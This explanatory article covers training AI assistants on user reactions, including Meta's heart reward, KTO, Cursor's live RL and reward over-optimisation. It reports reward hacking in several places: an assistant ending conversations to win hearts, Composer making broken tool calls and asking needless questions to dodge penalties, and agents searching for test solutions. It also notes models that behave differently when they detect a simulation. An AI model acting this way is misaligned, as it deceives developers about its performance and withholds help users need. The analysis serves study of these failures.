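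Meta instead gave each reward its own set of prompts. The assistant wrote four replies to a prompt, the reward model for that set picked the best one, and training made that reply more likely. A KL penalty kept the assistant close to the starting model. Each of the three tasks had a weight that set how much it counted. The weights for helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 in all three versions, while the weight for the heart reward was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

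| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart reactions in the A/B test | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average P[Love] score | Baseline | +18% | +33% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

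Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because only the differences between such scores matter. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference of 0.25 means that an annotator would prefer the baseline's reply to the 0.3 version's about 56% of the time, compared with about 52% for the 0.1 version. These estimates are rough because they apply the formula to average scores. The team judged the 0.1 version to be the better balance.

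The number of hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but their average length changed by no more than 2%.

### How the assistant learned to say goodbye

Users often sent a heart to end a conversation warmly. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The heart may have been for advice several messages earlier, but the log attached it to the farewell. P[Love] therefore learned to score farewells highly. When one of the assistant's four drafts ended the conversation, P[Love] tended to score it highest, and training made such endings more common.

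In one example, a user greeted the assistant, which replied that it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. In another, a user typed gibberish several times, and the version with a heart weight of 0.3 said goodbye each time. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

The word "bye" can explain only a small part of the increase in hearts. If the extra messages containing it earned hearts at twice the average rate, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase total hearts by about 2%, far less than 28%. Most of the increase probably came from the warmer tone, so a developer who penalised only the word "bye" would leave most of the effect in place.

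Meta's separate prompt sets may have made the problem worse, because the helpfulness model's scores didn't affect which draft won on the prompts used for the heart reward. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding a high P[Love] score only when the helpfulness score is also high. A farewell could then earn the reward after the user says goodnight, but not after the user says hello. They didn't test this, and instead limited the problem by lowering the weight on the heart reward.

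Nie and colleagues saw similar biases in thumbs-up ratings. Users tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common. They also tended to rate the final answer rather than the assistant's clarifying questions, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions. Because of these biases and noise, the team did not use such predictors as a direct reward.

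The team's main reward model, based on annotators' preferences, could also mislead them. It rated version 12's replies higher than its predecessor's on 70.7% of prompts from real users but only 43.7% of those from internal testing, and engagement depth fell by 2.9% in the live test. The team now treats a large gap between the two preference rates as a warning, and aims to keep the preference rate below 65%. That limit is only a rough guide, because version 14 reached 68.1% on real users' prompts and produced one of the largest gains in engagement.

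### How many prompts a rare reaction needs

In Meta's A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts. At a baseline rate of 0.1%, a million prompts produce about 1,000 hearts. The reported increases correspond to about 1,097 hearts for the 0.1 version and 1,280 for the 0.3 version. To check whether chance could explain such differences, Han and colleagues used a standard test:

z = (p₁ − p₀) / √[2p̄(1 − p̄) / N]

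Here p₀ and p₁ are the two heart rates, p̄ is their average and N is the number of prompts per version. The statistic z is the difference between the rates, measured in standard errors. A value above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level.

For the 0.1 version, z is 2.12 and the p-value is 0.034. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from 0.7% to 18.7%, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly twice the reported one. For the 0.3 version, z is 5.87, the p-value is about 4 in a billion, and the interval runs from 19% to 37%.

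Before a test, a team can estimate how many prompts it needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% level, the number per version is

N ≈ 7.85 · [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

To detect a 10% relative increase, such as a rise from 1% to 1.1%, a team would need:

| Baseline rate | Prompts per version |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6 million |
| 1% | 163,000 |
| 10% | 14,700 |
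| 50% | 1,600 |

For rare signals, the number of reactions matters more than the number of prompts. The baseline group would produce about 1,600 reactions in each of the first two rows, but would need ten times as many prompts at the lower rate. Smaller effects are much harder to detect. At a baseline of 0.1%, detecting a 5% increase would take about 6.4 million prompts per version. With a million, Meta's test had only about a 56% chance of detecting a true increase of 9.7%.

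These calculations treat every prompt as independent, but Meta assigned users to versions, and one user can send many prompts. Someone who puts a heart on every response might add 30 hearts to one version's total, and the formula would count them as 30 independent pieces of evidence. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) warns that ignoring this kind of correlation makes the results look more certain than they are.

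A common approximation multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per user and ρ is the correlation between reactions from the same user. If each user sent ten prompts and the correlation was 0.05, the variance would be 1.45 times as large, and the p-value for the 0.1 version would rise from 0.034 to about 0.08. A 17% increase in variance would be enough to make that result non-significant. The result for the 0.3 version would become non-significant only if the variance were about nine times as large.

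A team with the full log can estimate the correct variance with the *delta method*, which *Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* (2018) explains for tests of this kind. It works with each user's totals:

Var(R) ≈ Var(Sᵢ − R · Nᵢ) / (K · N̄²)

Here R is the overall heart rate, Sᵢ is the number of hearts from user i, Nᵢ is the number of prompts that user sent, K is the number of users and N̄ is the average number of prompts per user. Nie and colleagues also calculated their margins of error from users' totals.

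### KTO, a method without a reward model

Developers can also train directly on logged replies, making liked ones more likely and disliked ones less likely. An established method, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), needs no separate reward model but requires pairs of replies to the same prompt. Users normally see one reply at a time, so *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a loss for single replies. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who studied how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point.

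For a logged reply y in conversation x, KTO first calculates

r = ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is the starting model. If training has doubled the reply's probability, r is 0.69. The loss then depends on the rating:

liked reply: λ₊ · [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))]

disliked reply: λ₋ · [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))]

The function σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If β is 0.1, z₀ is 2 and both λ weights are 1, a liked reply with r = 12 has a loss of 0.27, and a disliked reply with the same r has a loss of 0.73. Training reduces the loss by raising r for liked replies and lowering it for disliked ones.

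The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the trained and starting models. If training makes a liked reply more likely through a crude change that affects everything the model writes, z₀ rises too and the loss barely improves, so the model has to learn what is specific to the liked replies. Calculating z₀ exactly is slow, so the training program estimates it by pairing prompts with replies to other prompts and averaging their values of r. It replaces a negative average with 0. When Ethayarajh and colleagues removed z₀, a model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 53.5 to 49.5.

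The constant β controls how quickly the loss levels off as r moves away from z₀. With β = 0.1, if r for a liked reply is 60 below z₀, the loss is about a hundred times less sensitive to changes in r than it is at z₀. Liked replies to which the model assigns extremely low probability therefore have almost no effect on training. This helps if the user pressed the wrong button, but it can also prevent the model from learning from a difficult and useful example.

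*Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) compares KTO with *binary classifier optimisation*, which uses cross-entropy and so keeps learning strongly from such examples. This can be a disadvantage. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced KTO's curve with a logarithmic one, the mathematics score fell from 53.5 to 42.5.

The weights λ₊ and λ₋ correct for unequal numbers of likes and dislikes. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend making the total weight of the likes 1 to 1.5 times that of the dislikes. For a log with 180 likes and 50 dislikes, a developer could set λ₊ to 1 and λ₋ between 2.4 and 3.6. If avoiding harmful replies matters more than producing excellent ones, the dislikes may need more weight.

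In the main comparison, KTO scored 53.5 on the mathematics problems and DPO scored 40.0. KTO still scored 50.0 when the team kept only one reply from each pair. In another experiment, a model trained with KTO on single replies beat reference answers 63% of the time, against 60% for DPO, a difference within the margin of error. However, the team made its likes and dislikes by splitting up existing comparisons. Real users' ratings are less balanced, and Ethayarajh and colleagues call for tests in deployed products.

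### Choosing between the two methods

KTO is simpler because it needs no separate reward model and no new replies during training. It suits a product with plenty of likes and dislikes from a recent version of the assistant. It is less suitable for hearts, which have no negative counterpart. If a developer counted each reply without a heart as a dislike, there would be 999 dislikes for every heart. To balance them, each heart would need about a thousand times the weight of a dislike, so a single accidental heart would have a large effect.

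A reward model suits such a signal better. It can score new replies as the assistant changes, and developers can use it to compare versions before release. They can also test it before training the assistant, which is how Meta found that P[Love] was poor at judging facts. However, the assistant can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes during training.

Neither method removes bias in the ratings. If users give more hearts to farewells, KTO will also make farewells more likely. When users disagree, KTO with equal weights favours the majority view in the data. Most users may not hold that view, because some people leave far more ratings than others.

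### Clicks on OPPO phones

*ToolRec* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent use of KTO at the phone maker OPPO, whose assistant Xiaobu has over 150 million monthly users. Xiaobu suggests follow-up requests, such as "Clear device cache" when someone complains of a slow phone. The team counted a set of suggestions as liked if the user clicked any of them, and as disliked otherwise.

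They also weighted each example by how often the user clicks. Not clicking is stronger evidence when the user often clicks, so it counted more. Clicks from people who rarely click also counted more. The weights stayed between 0.75 and 1.25.

In April 2026, the team tested several versions for a week, each on 5% of traffic in the main market:

| | Click rate, all users | Click rate, rare clickers | Suggestions judged relevant |
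|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on clicks | 30.95% | 9.39% | 97.1% |
| Standard KTO | 31.67% | 9.04% | 95.6% |
| Weighted KTO | 31.98% | 9.45% | 95.7% |

Standard KTO raised the overall click rate but lowered it among people who rarely click, probably because frequent clickers supplied most of the positive examples. The weighted version avoided this drop.

Part of the weighted version's gain may have come from how Luo and colleagues treated suggestions for actions that the phone could carry out, such as freeing up storage. They wanted Xiaobu to make more of these suggestions, so they gave clicks on them up to 2.25 times the normal weight and ignored cases where users didn't click. The model could therefore learn that users wanted such a suggestion, but not that they found it unhelpful.

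Another AI model judged whether the suggestions were relevant, and the share it approved fell after both kinds of training. Luo and colleagues think this is because training made the suggestions match users' preferences at the expense of staying close to the conversation. The fall is hard to confirm because the model judged only 1,000 examples from each version, and chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one between 97.1% and 95.7% about 9% of the time. The test could easily miss a one-point loss in relevance, although it could detect a one-point gain in clicks because the click rates come from more than three million sets of suggestions per version.

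## Updating a model within hours of use: Cursor's coding assistant

The teams at OPPO and Meta trained on logs of past user reactions. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, trains on reactions from the last few hours, releases the updated model and repeats the process several times a day. It has described training two models this way: Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, and Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. For both, the reward the model received when it did nothing mattered a lot.

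(SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, and Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the product became Grok Build on November 30. The published accounts are older and use the original name.)

### When Tab should stay silent

Tab makes a prediction every time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, over 400 million requests a day in total. If it shows a suggestion, the programmer can press the Tab key to accept it or keep typing. Unwanted suggestions are distracting, and a smarter model can't avoid them all, because the code so far doesn't always show what the programmer will do next. When it doesn't, Tab should show nothing.

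Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe an older solution, which the programmer Parth Thakkar found in the rival assistant GitHub Copilot in 2022. A small separate model scored each suggestion on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor wanted Tab itself to stop producing suggestions that users would reject, so it trained the model with rewards. The published example uses these:

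| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| The user accepts the suggestion | +0.75 |
| The user rejects the suggestion | −0.25 |
| Tab shows nothing | 0 |

If p is the probability that the user accepts, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive when p is above 25% and negative when it is below. Since showing nothing earns 0, the model does best by showing only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. A developer who prefers another threshold t can reward an acceptance with 1 − t and a rejection with −t. The choice depends on how annoying the developer thinks a bad suggestion is. At 25%, one accepted suggestion offsets three rejected ones. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether Tab can jump to another part of the code and suggest more there.

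A threshold avoids problems with two simpler measures. Suppose Tab has 300 chances to make a suggestion, and users would accept 90% of its suggestions in the first hundred, 40% in the second hundred and 10% in the third.

| Tab makes suggestions in | Accepted | Share of suggestions accepted | Accepted per chance | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first hundred cases | 90 | 90% | 30% | 65 |
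| The first two hundred | 130 | 65% | 43% | 80 |
| All three hundred | 140 | 47% | 47% | 65 |

A team that maximises the acceptance rate would choose the first version, which in the second hundred cases omits 40 suggestions that users would have accepted. Cognition's *The Golden Metrics* criticises Copilot on these grounds and proposes counting accepted characters per opportunity, which it says companies can't improve by cutting corners. But that measure doesn't penalise suggestions for distracting users. If all suggestions are the same length, the third version scores highest on it, even though users reject 160 of that version's suggestions. The second version scores highest on the threshold reward.

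### How the policy gradient works

Cursor trained Tab with a *policy gradient* method. The model varies its behaviour, the system records the reward for each action, and training makes well-rewarded actions more likely. The formula is

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ ln π(a|s, θ) · R(s, a) ]

Here s is the state of the user's code, and a is the model's action, either a particular suggestion or silence. The weights θ are the numbers that training adjusts, and π(a|s, θ) is the probability that a model with those weights takes action a in state s. R(s, a) is the reward for that action, and J(θ) is the average reward. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of change in the weights that increases a quantity fastest. E is an average over the states of users' code and the model's actions in them.

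Suppose a simple model has one weight, which sets its probability of showing a suggestion through the same σ function that KTO uses, and that probability is currently 50%. An accepted suggestion pushes the weight up by 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, and a rejected one pushes it down by 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Showing nothing has a reward of 0, so it doesn't affect the weight. If users accept 40% of suggestions, the average push is +0.0375, counting the half of cases in which the model shows nothing, so suggestions become more common. At a 20% acceptance rate, the average push is −0.0125 and suggestions become rarer.

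A model that has become too quiet recovers slowly, because it rarely shows suggestions and so gets little evidence that it should show more. If the simple model shows suggestions only 1% of the time, and users would accept 40% of them, the average push falls to about +0.0015, which is 25 times weaker than before.

The formula holds only for on-policy data, and after one update the reactions already collected come from the previous version. Suppose Tab used to suggest too many comments, and users rejected most of them. The first update makes Tab suggest comments less often. The new version may suggest them only where users want them, but most of the comment suggestions in the old batch were rejected, so training on it again would make them too rare. Reweighting the old data can partly correct for this. Cursor instead releases the new version and collects new reactions. In September 2025, releasing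 a version and gathering the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

### What an accepted suggestion doesn't show

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If these are relative changes over the same amount of typing, users accepted about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the improvement came almost entirely from showing fewer unwanted suggestions. For example, if users had accepted 300 of 1,000 suggestions before and rejected 700, they would now accept 303 and reject 487.

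A programmer usually presses Tab to accept a suggestion before running the code, so an acceptance shows only that the suggestion looked right. For example, a loop that skips the last item in a list looks almost the same as a correct one. An acceptance also doesn't show whether the programmer rewrote the code a minute later, or whether reading the suggestion took longer than typing the line would have.

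GitHub partly deals with this by also counting how much accepted text users keep. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new Copilot model produced 20% more accepted and retained characters and had a 12% higher acceptance rate.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer takes on larger jobs, such as fixing a login error, for which it can search the code, edit several files and run the tests. Cursor first trains it in simulated working environments. These reproduce a programmer's computer fairly well but the programmer much less well, so Jackson and colleagues added training on live use. Federico Cassano, a research lead at Cursor, explains in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that even the simulated computer has to be as realistic as possible, because the model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment and then behaves differently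 than it does with users.

Live training can't replace simulation. Cassano points out that people stop using a bad model and so give it no feedback. Live training is also less efficient. In simulation, the model might attempt one task 16 times, and if 12 attempts succeed, training can favour whatever distinguished those 12. A live request gets only one attempt. If it fails, it's unclear from the reward whether the model did badly or the task was too hard, and a user has had to deal with the failure.

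Each cycle of live training has five steps:

1. Cursor serves the current version and records how users respond. Feedback on an edit usually arrives within an hour.
2. Its software turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. The training program calculates how to change the model's weights and applies the changes.
4. Cursor runs the new version on fixed tests and looks for significant drops in performance.
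5. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts collecting responses to it.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Jackson and colleagues found that the rewards were noisy even with fresh data, so each update needs a large batch. They say older data would make over-optimisation more likely.

The fixed tests include CursorBench, a set of programming tasks from the company's own engineers. Naman Jain (2026) explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that the company traces finished code back to the request that produced it, which gives a realistic task with a known solution. These requests are short and often ambiguous. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median description is 390 characters and the median solution changes 181 lines. Cursor also tests how models handle ambiguous requests and whether they leave code alone when the user has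 only asked a question. CursorBench is the only test that Jackson and colleagues name in their account of the five-hour cycle.

When updates are frequent, such checks can miss a gradual decline. Suppose each version scores 0.2% lower than the one before, too little for any single comparison to detect. At one update every five hours, a hundred updates take about three weeks, and by then the score has fallen by 18%. A team therefore needs to compare new versions with a fixed older one as well as with the latest.

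### Reading the A/B results

Jackson and colleagues report three changes from A/B tests of live training on Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that persist in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-ups from users | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

Heule and Katz explain in *Continually improving our agent harness* how Cursor measures the first two kinds of signal. Cursor checks at fixed intervals what fraction of the agent's changes remain in the user's code. It also uses a language model to read the user's next message for signs that the agent succeeded, such as moving on to the next feature, or failed, such as pasting in an error report.

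All three changes are improvements, but they are hard to judge because the published figures omit the starting rates, the number of users and the margins of error. The faster replies may also have contributed to the fall in complaints. At Chai, adding a one-second delay shortened conversations.

The share of edits that users keep has a weakness similar to the acceptance rate's. Suppose Composer receives 70 safe requests, where users keep 90% of its edits, and 30 risky ones, where they keep half. If it edits code in every case, users keep 78% of the edits. If it edits code only for the safe requests, the share rises to 90%, but users miss out on 15 edits they would have kept. The share is therefore of little use unless the team also tracks how often the model edits code.

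### Broken tool calls on hard tasks

Composer reads files and runs commands by writing *tool calls*, which are instructions for another program to carry out. An invalid call does nothing useful. Cursor originally dropped examples with invalid calls from the training data, and Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

To illustrate the incentive with invented numbers, suppose a success earns +1, a failure earns −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of completing a hard task.

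| Action on the hard task | Reward before the fix | Reward after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Try and succeed (20% of attempts) | +1 | +1 |
| Try and fail (80% of attempts) | −1 | −1 |
| Average for trying | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Make a broken tool call | None, because Cursor dropped the example | −1 |

In the policy gradient, leaving out an example has much the same effect as giving it a reward of 0. Training therefore encouraged broken calls only indirectly. It made genuine attempts at hard tasks less likely, which made the alternatives more likely, because the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to 1. On easy tasks genuine attempts earned a positive reward, so the model kept making them. The reward had a threshold, as Tab's did, but here nobody had intended the model to give up below it.

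Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls in the data as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they discovered it. Such a problem might show up in the error monitoring that Heule and Katz describe, which raises an alert when a model's tool errors rise well above their usual level. An overall error rate could still hide an increase that occurs only on hard tasks, so it helps to break the rate down by difficulty.

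Dropping other kinds of failure from the data can have similar effects. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* cites earlier research in which developers excluded answers that exceeded the length limit, and the model's answers then grew longer too quickly. This was probably because the overlong answers did not receive the penalty that short wrong answers did. The Composer 2 team kept overlong answers in its data.

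### Questions in place of risky edits

The second problem involved behaviour that is often desirable. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it received no penalty for code it didn't write. It began to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Here is an invented example in which users keep 40% of the edits Composer makes to a difficult piece of code:

| Action on the risky request | Reward |
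|---|---|
| Edit, and the user keeps the change (40% of edits) | +1 |
| Edit, and the user rejects the change (60% of edits) | −1 |
| Average for editing | −0.2 |
| Ask a clarifying question | 0 |

In this case, asking a question earns a better reward than editing, whether or not the question is useful. Once the user has answered, the model faces the same choice again, so it can ask another question. Jackson and colleagues write that, because of a quirk in the reward, "the incentive never reverses". Without intervention, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply. The team noticed the decline by monitoring how often Composer edited code, then changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate.

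They don't describe the new reward. Penalising every question would bring back the opposite fault, in which the agent edits code before it understands the request. One possible rule is to give a question the same reward as the edit that eventually follows it, minus a small charge for the user's time. With a charge of 0.1, the choices would be:

| Action on the risky request | Chance that the user keeps the edit | Average reward |
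|---|---|---|
| Edit at once | 40% | −0.2 |
| Ask a useful question, then edit | 80% | +0.5 |
| Ask a useless question, then edit | 40% | −0.3 |

Now the model gains by asking a question only when the answer makes a good edit sufficiently more likely. It would still gain from any other response that earned 0, such as a long explanation with no edit. To prevent this, the developer has to score every way a conversation can end, including those that produce no code.

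### An assistant that could learn not to help

The same problem can arise in an assistant that decides for itself when to offer help, such as Coco, which Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) built for *Deep Personalization*. Coco watches the user's screen, and treats engaging with an offer as positive feedback and rejecting it as negative. The team warns that if Coco learned only from these reactions, it might offer help less and less often, and would then receive less feedback to correct the mistake.

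To prevent this, Coco's model checks its record for signs that the user needed help while it was silent, such as repeating the same operation many times, getting stuck, or asking an AI for help. Coco then treats its silence as a mistake and learns from a revised decision. Some of these corrections will be wrong, since a user may be happy repeating an operation. Shao and colleagues accept that the method finds only possible needs, and rely on later reactions to correct it.

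Ten people used Coco on their own computers for a week. The team measured its timing with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if an assistant catches most real needs and rarely interrupts without reason. The average rose from 0.199 to 0.515. Six of the ten received no suggestion they found helpful on the first day, but all six received at least one later. The score probably overstates Coco's performance, because it counts a missed need only when the user asked for help, and people often want help without asking. Everyone also used the full system, so we can't tell from the study how much the penalty for silence contributed.

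Encouraging an assistant to act has a downside too. In a test with simulated users, adapting the same 9-billion-parameter model to each user's preferences raised the share of real needs it caught from 17% to 49%, but also raised its false-alarm rate from 5% to 25%.

### Do real users expose reward hacks?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, since it can exploit a flaw anywhere between data collection and the reward calculation. But they argue that hacks are harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get work done and won't tolerate cheating, so each attempted hack works like a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model.

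That condition is the weak point in the argument, because a reward hack is a case where the reward fails to capture what users want. Both of Composer's hacks developed during live training with real users. A broken tool call may well have annoyed the user, but the annoyance couldn't affect training while Cursor was dropping those examples. The clarifying questions were harder for users to object to, because each one could seem like reasonable caution and no single user could see that Composer was editing less often overall. The engineers discovered the overall drop in editing through their monitoring.

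Simulated training also has better defences than the argument suggests, since Cursor has found reward hacking in it without involving users. Cursor trained Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, on many more artificial tasks, and some of these led to reward hacking. The company found the problems with automated monitoring tools, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). In AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), Lee Robinson of Cursor describes agents that searched a project's history, or the internet, for the finished solution to a test. Cursor responded by removing the history and restricting which websites the agents could reach.

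The claim is more convincing for failures that users notice quickly and that the log records. If Composer's code doesn't run, the programmer usually finds out within minutes and asks for a correction. The next update includes that complaint, and a model that often produces such code loses reward. A simulation might miss the same failure if its tests were incomplete.

The argument is much less convincing when the fault takes longer to appear. Code that fails only on the last day of a leap year can remain in a project for years, and until it fails, it counts as an edit that persisted. Even a fault that appears after three weeks is found about a hundred updates too late at Cursor's fastest pace. Live users protect against security flaws they never notice no better than a simulation does, and possibly worse, because a simulation can include a test for the flaw.

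Live tests catch some problems that fixed tests miss. Naman Jain notes that an agent's work can satisfy an automatic grader and still feel worse to the programmer using it. Cursor therefore tracks several measures of live use and looks for changes that are consistent across them. This makes it harder for a model to look better by exploiting one measure, but it doesn't help with faults that don't show up in any of them.

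Outsiders can't test the claim much further, since Cassano declined to describe Composer's reward signal in the Sequoia interview.

### Later developments at Cursor and elsewhere

The March 2026 account remains the most detailed public description of Composer's live training. A later product page, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, still describes using people's interactions as rewards and releasing an improved version several times a day. Robinson's talk also describes a less direct use of feedback, in which Cursor classifies the weaknesses that users report through thumbs ratings and comments, then builds tests and harder training tasks around them. Some of these tests address the problem of unnecessary questions by examining when an agent should ask for clarification and when it should trust a user who has already confirmed a decision.

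Composer 2.5 also learned from written hints during simulated training. If the model tried to use a tool that didn't exist, the training program inserted a reminder of the available tools at that point and trained the model towards what it would have done with the reminder. Kleine Buening and colleagues used complaints from users in a similar way. Training on a hint corrects the faulty step directly, whereas a reward at the end of a long task doesn't identify which of hundreds of steps went wrong.

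Other makers of coding assistants have published less about training on live reactions. GitHub describes using reinforcement learning and frequent model updates for Copilot's edit suggestions, but neither requires training on live reactions. Cognition, which makes the rival editor Windsurf, has questioned the usual focus on acceptance rates. Its *Windsurf Tab v2* describes making "aggression", or how readily the tool offers suggestions, a goal in itself and reports 25% to 75% more accepted code.

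Cassano said Cursor was shortening its update cycle at the time, but would have to lengthen it again as agents take on longer jobs. A user who returns after several hours can judge the finished work, and Jackson and colleagues expect this feedback to be clearer than reactions to single edits. There will also be less of it, so collecting enough data for each update will take longer.

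## How hard to optimise a rating

Developers can optimise a rating harder by giving it more weight among the rewards, relaxing the KL penalty or training for longer. To find or delay the point where over-optimisation begins, they need to know why the rating stops tracking how helpful the responses are.

### Four ways a rating fails

Manheim and Garrabrant call the simplest failure *regressional*. If a score is the true quality plus random error, the replies with the highest scores tend to have errors in their favour as well as high quality. Suppose quality and error each have a variance of 1. A reply that scores 2 points above average is then only 1 point better than average, on average. More ratings help, because errors such as accidental clicks partly cancel out. If they halve the variance of the error, a reply with the same score is on average 1.33 points better than average. Some error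 will remain, because ratings always depend partly on things other than how much a reply helped. But if errors are normally distributed and independent of quality, a higher score still means a better reply on average.

In an *extremal* failure, optimisation pushes replies into a range where the usual relationship no longer holds. Suppose the logged replies are 50 to 300 words long, and the longer ones get more thumbs-up because they are more complete. A reward model may then give its highest scores to 2,000-word replies that users don't want to read. A million more ratings of replies under 300 words wouldn't correct this, but a few hundred ratings of very long ones might. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation.

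A *causal* failure occurs when training changes something that accompanied good help but didn't produce it. For example, Meta's assistant learned to say goodbye sooner, but this didn't solve any more problems. The flattery in the home-repair example is also a causal failure, because praise raises the rating directly without improving the advice. With a larger log, the developer would only measure the misleading correlation more precisely. The developer needs an experiment, such as adding praise to randomly chosen replies and checking whether more repairs succeed.

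In an *adversarial* failure, someone with different goals exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the possibly invented example of a reward for dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. Similarly, if a company paid the creators of chat characters for each thumbs-up, some would write characters that beg for ratings. Adversarial failures also occur when users plant false claims through ratings, or when a model learns to influence its raters. Collecting more ratings doesn't fix this if they come from the same source.

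### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as optimisation continues. Having people judge every reply would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true quality. They used this "gold" model to label the better reply in each of 100,000 pairs and trained proxy reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. In the main comparison, the proxies had up to 3 billion parameters.

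They tested reinforcement learning and *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes n replies and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score is roughly

best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b·d)

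reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b come from fitting the curve to the data, separately for each method. A larger a means a faster early gain, and a larger b means an earlier peak. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the curve can be worked out by hand. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, it gives:

| Replies to choose from | KL divergence | d | Gain in true reward |
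|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = a/2b = 2 and falls to zero at d = 4, twice that distance. Stopping at d = 1, half the best distance, still gives 75% of the maximum gain. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies should therefore stop early.

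Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. They attribute the shortfall in early gains mostly to regressional failure and the later fall mostly to extremal failure. Larger proxy models had a smaller b. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a safe KL value for one method is a poor guide to a safe value for the other. Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits such methods when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score.

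The developer of a live assistant can't use these curves to decide where to stop optimising, because a live assistant has no gold model and nobody has a record of how much each reply helped. A developer with an accurate measure of help could train on that instead. The curves also show only the damage from a proxy that predicts the labels badly, because the gold model's choices were correct by definition. Users' ratings can themselves be wrong about how much a reply helped, and a reward model that predicted those ratings perfectly would still reward flattery.

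### How much data, and from which replies

Gao and colleagues found that more data reduced over-optimisation, but had no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If a reward model learned from M comparisons and the developer allows a KL divergence of K, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

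Training can be thought of as selecting good replies from among many. If quality is normally distributed, the best of N replies exceeds the average by roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations. M comparisons cover at most 2M replies, which limits how good a reply the developer can identify. A KL divergence much larger than ln M therefore increases the risk but not the possible gain.

By this formula, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln M, from 6.9 to 13.8. The KL limit can then double too, but the gain rises by only 41%. Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters, not by users. The formula explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain, even when random noise changed a third of the labels. They selected and reweighted existing replies rather than training a new policy.

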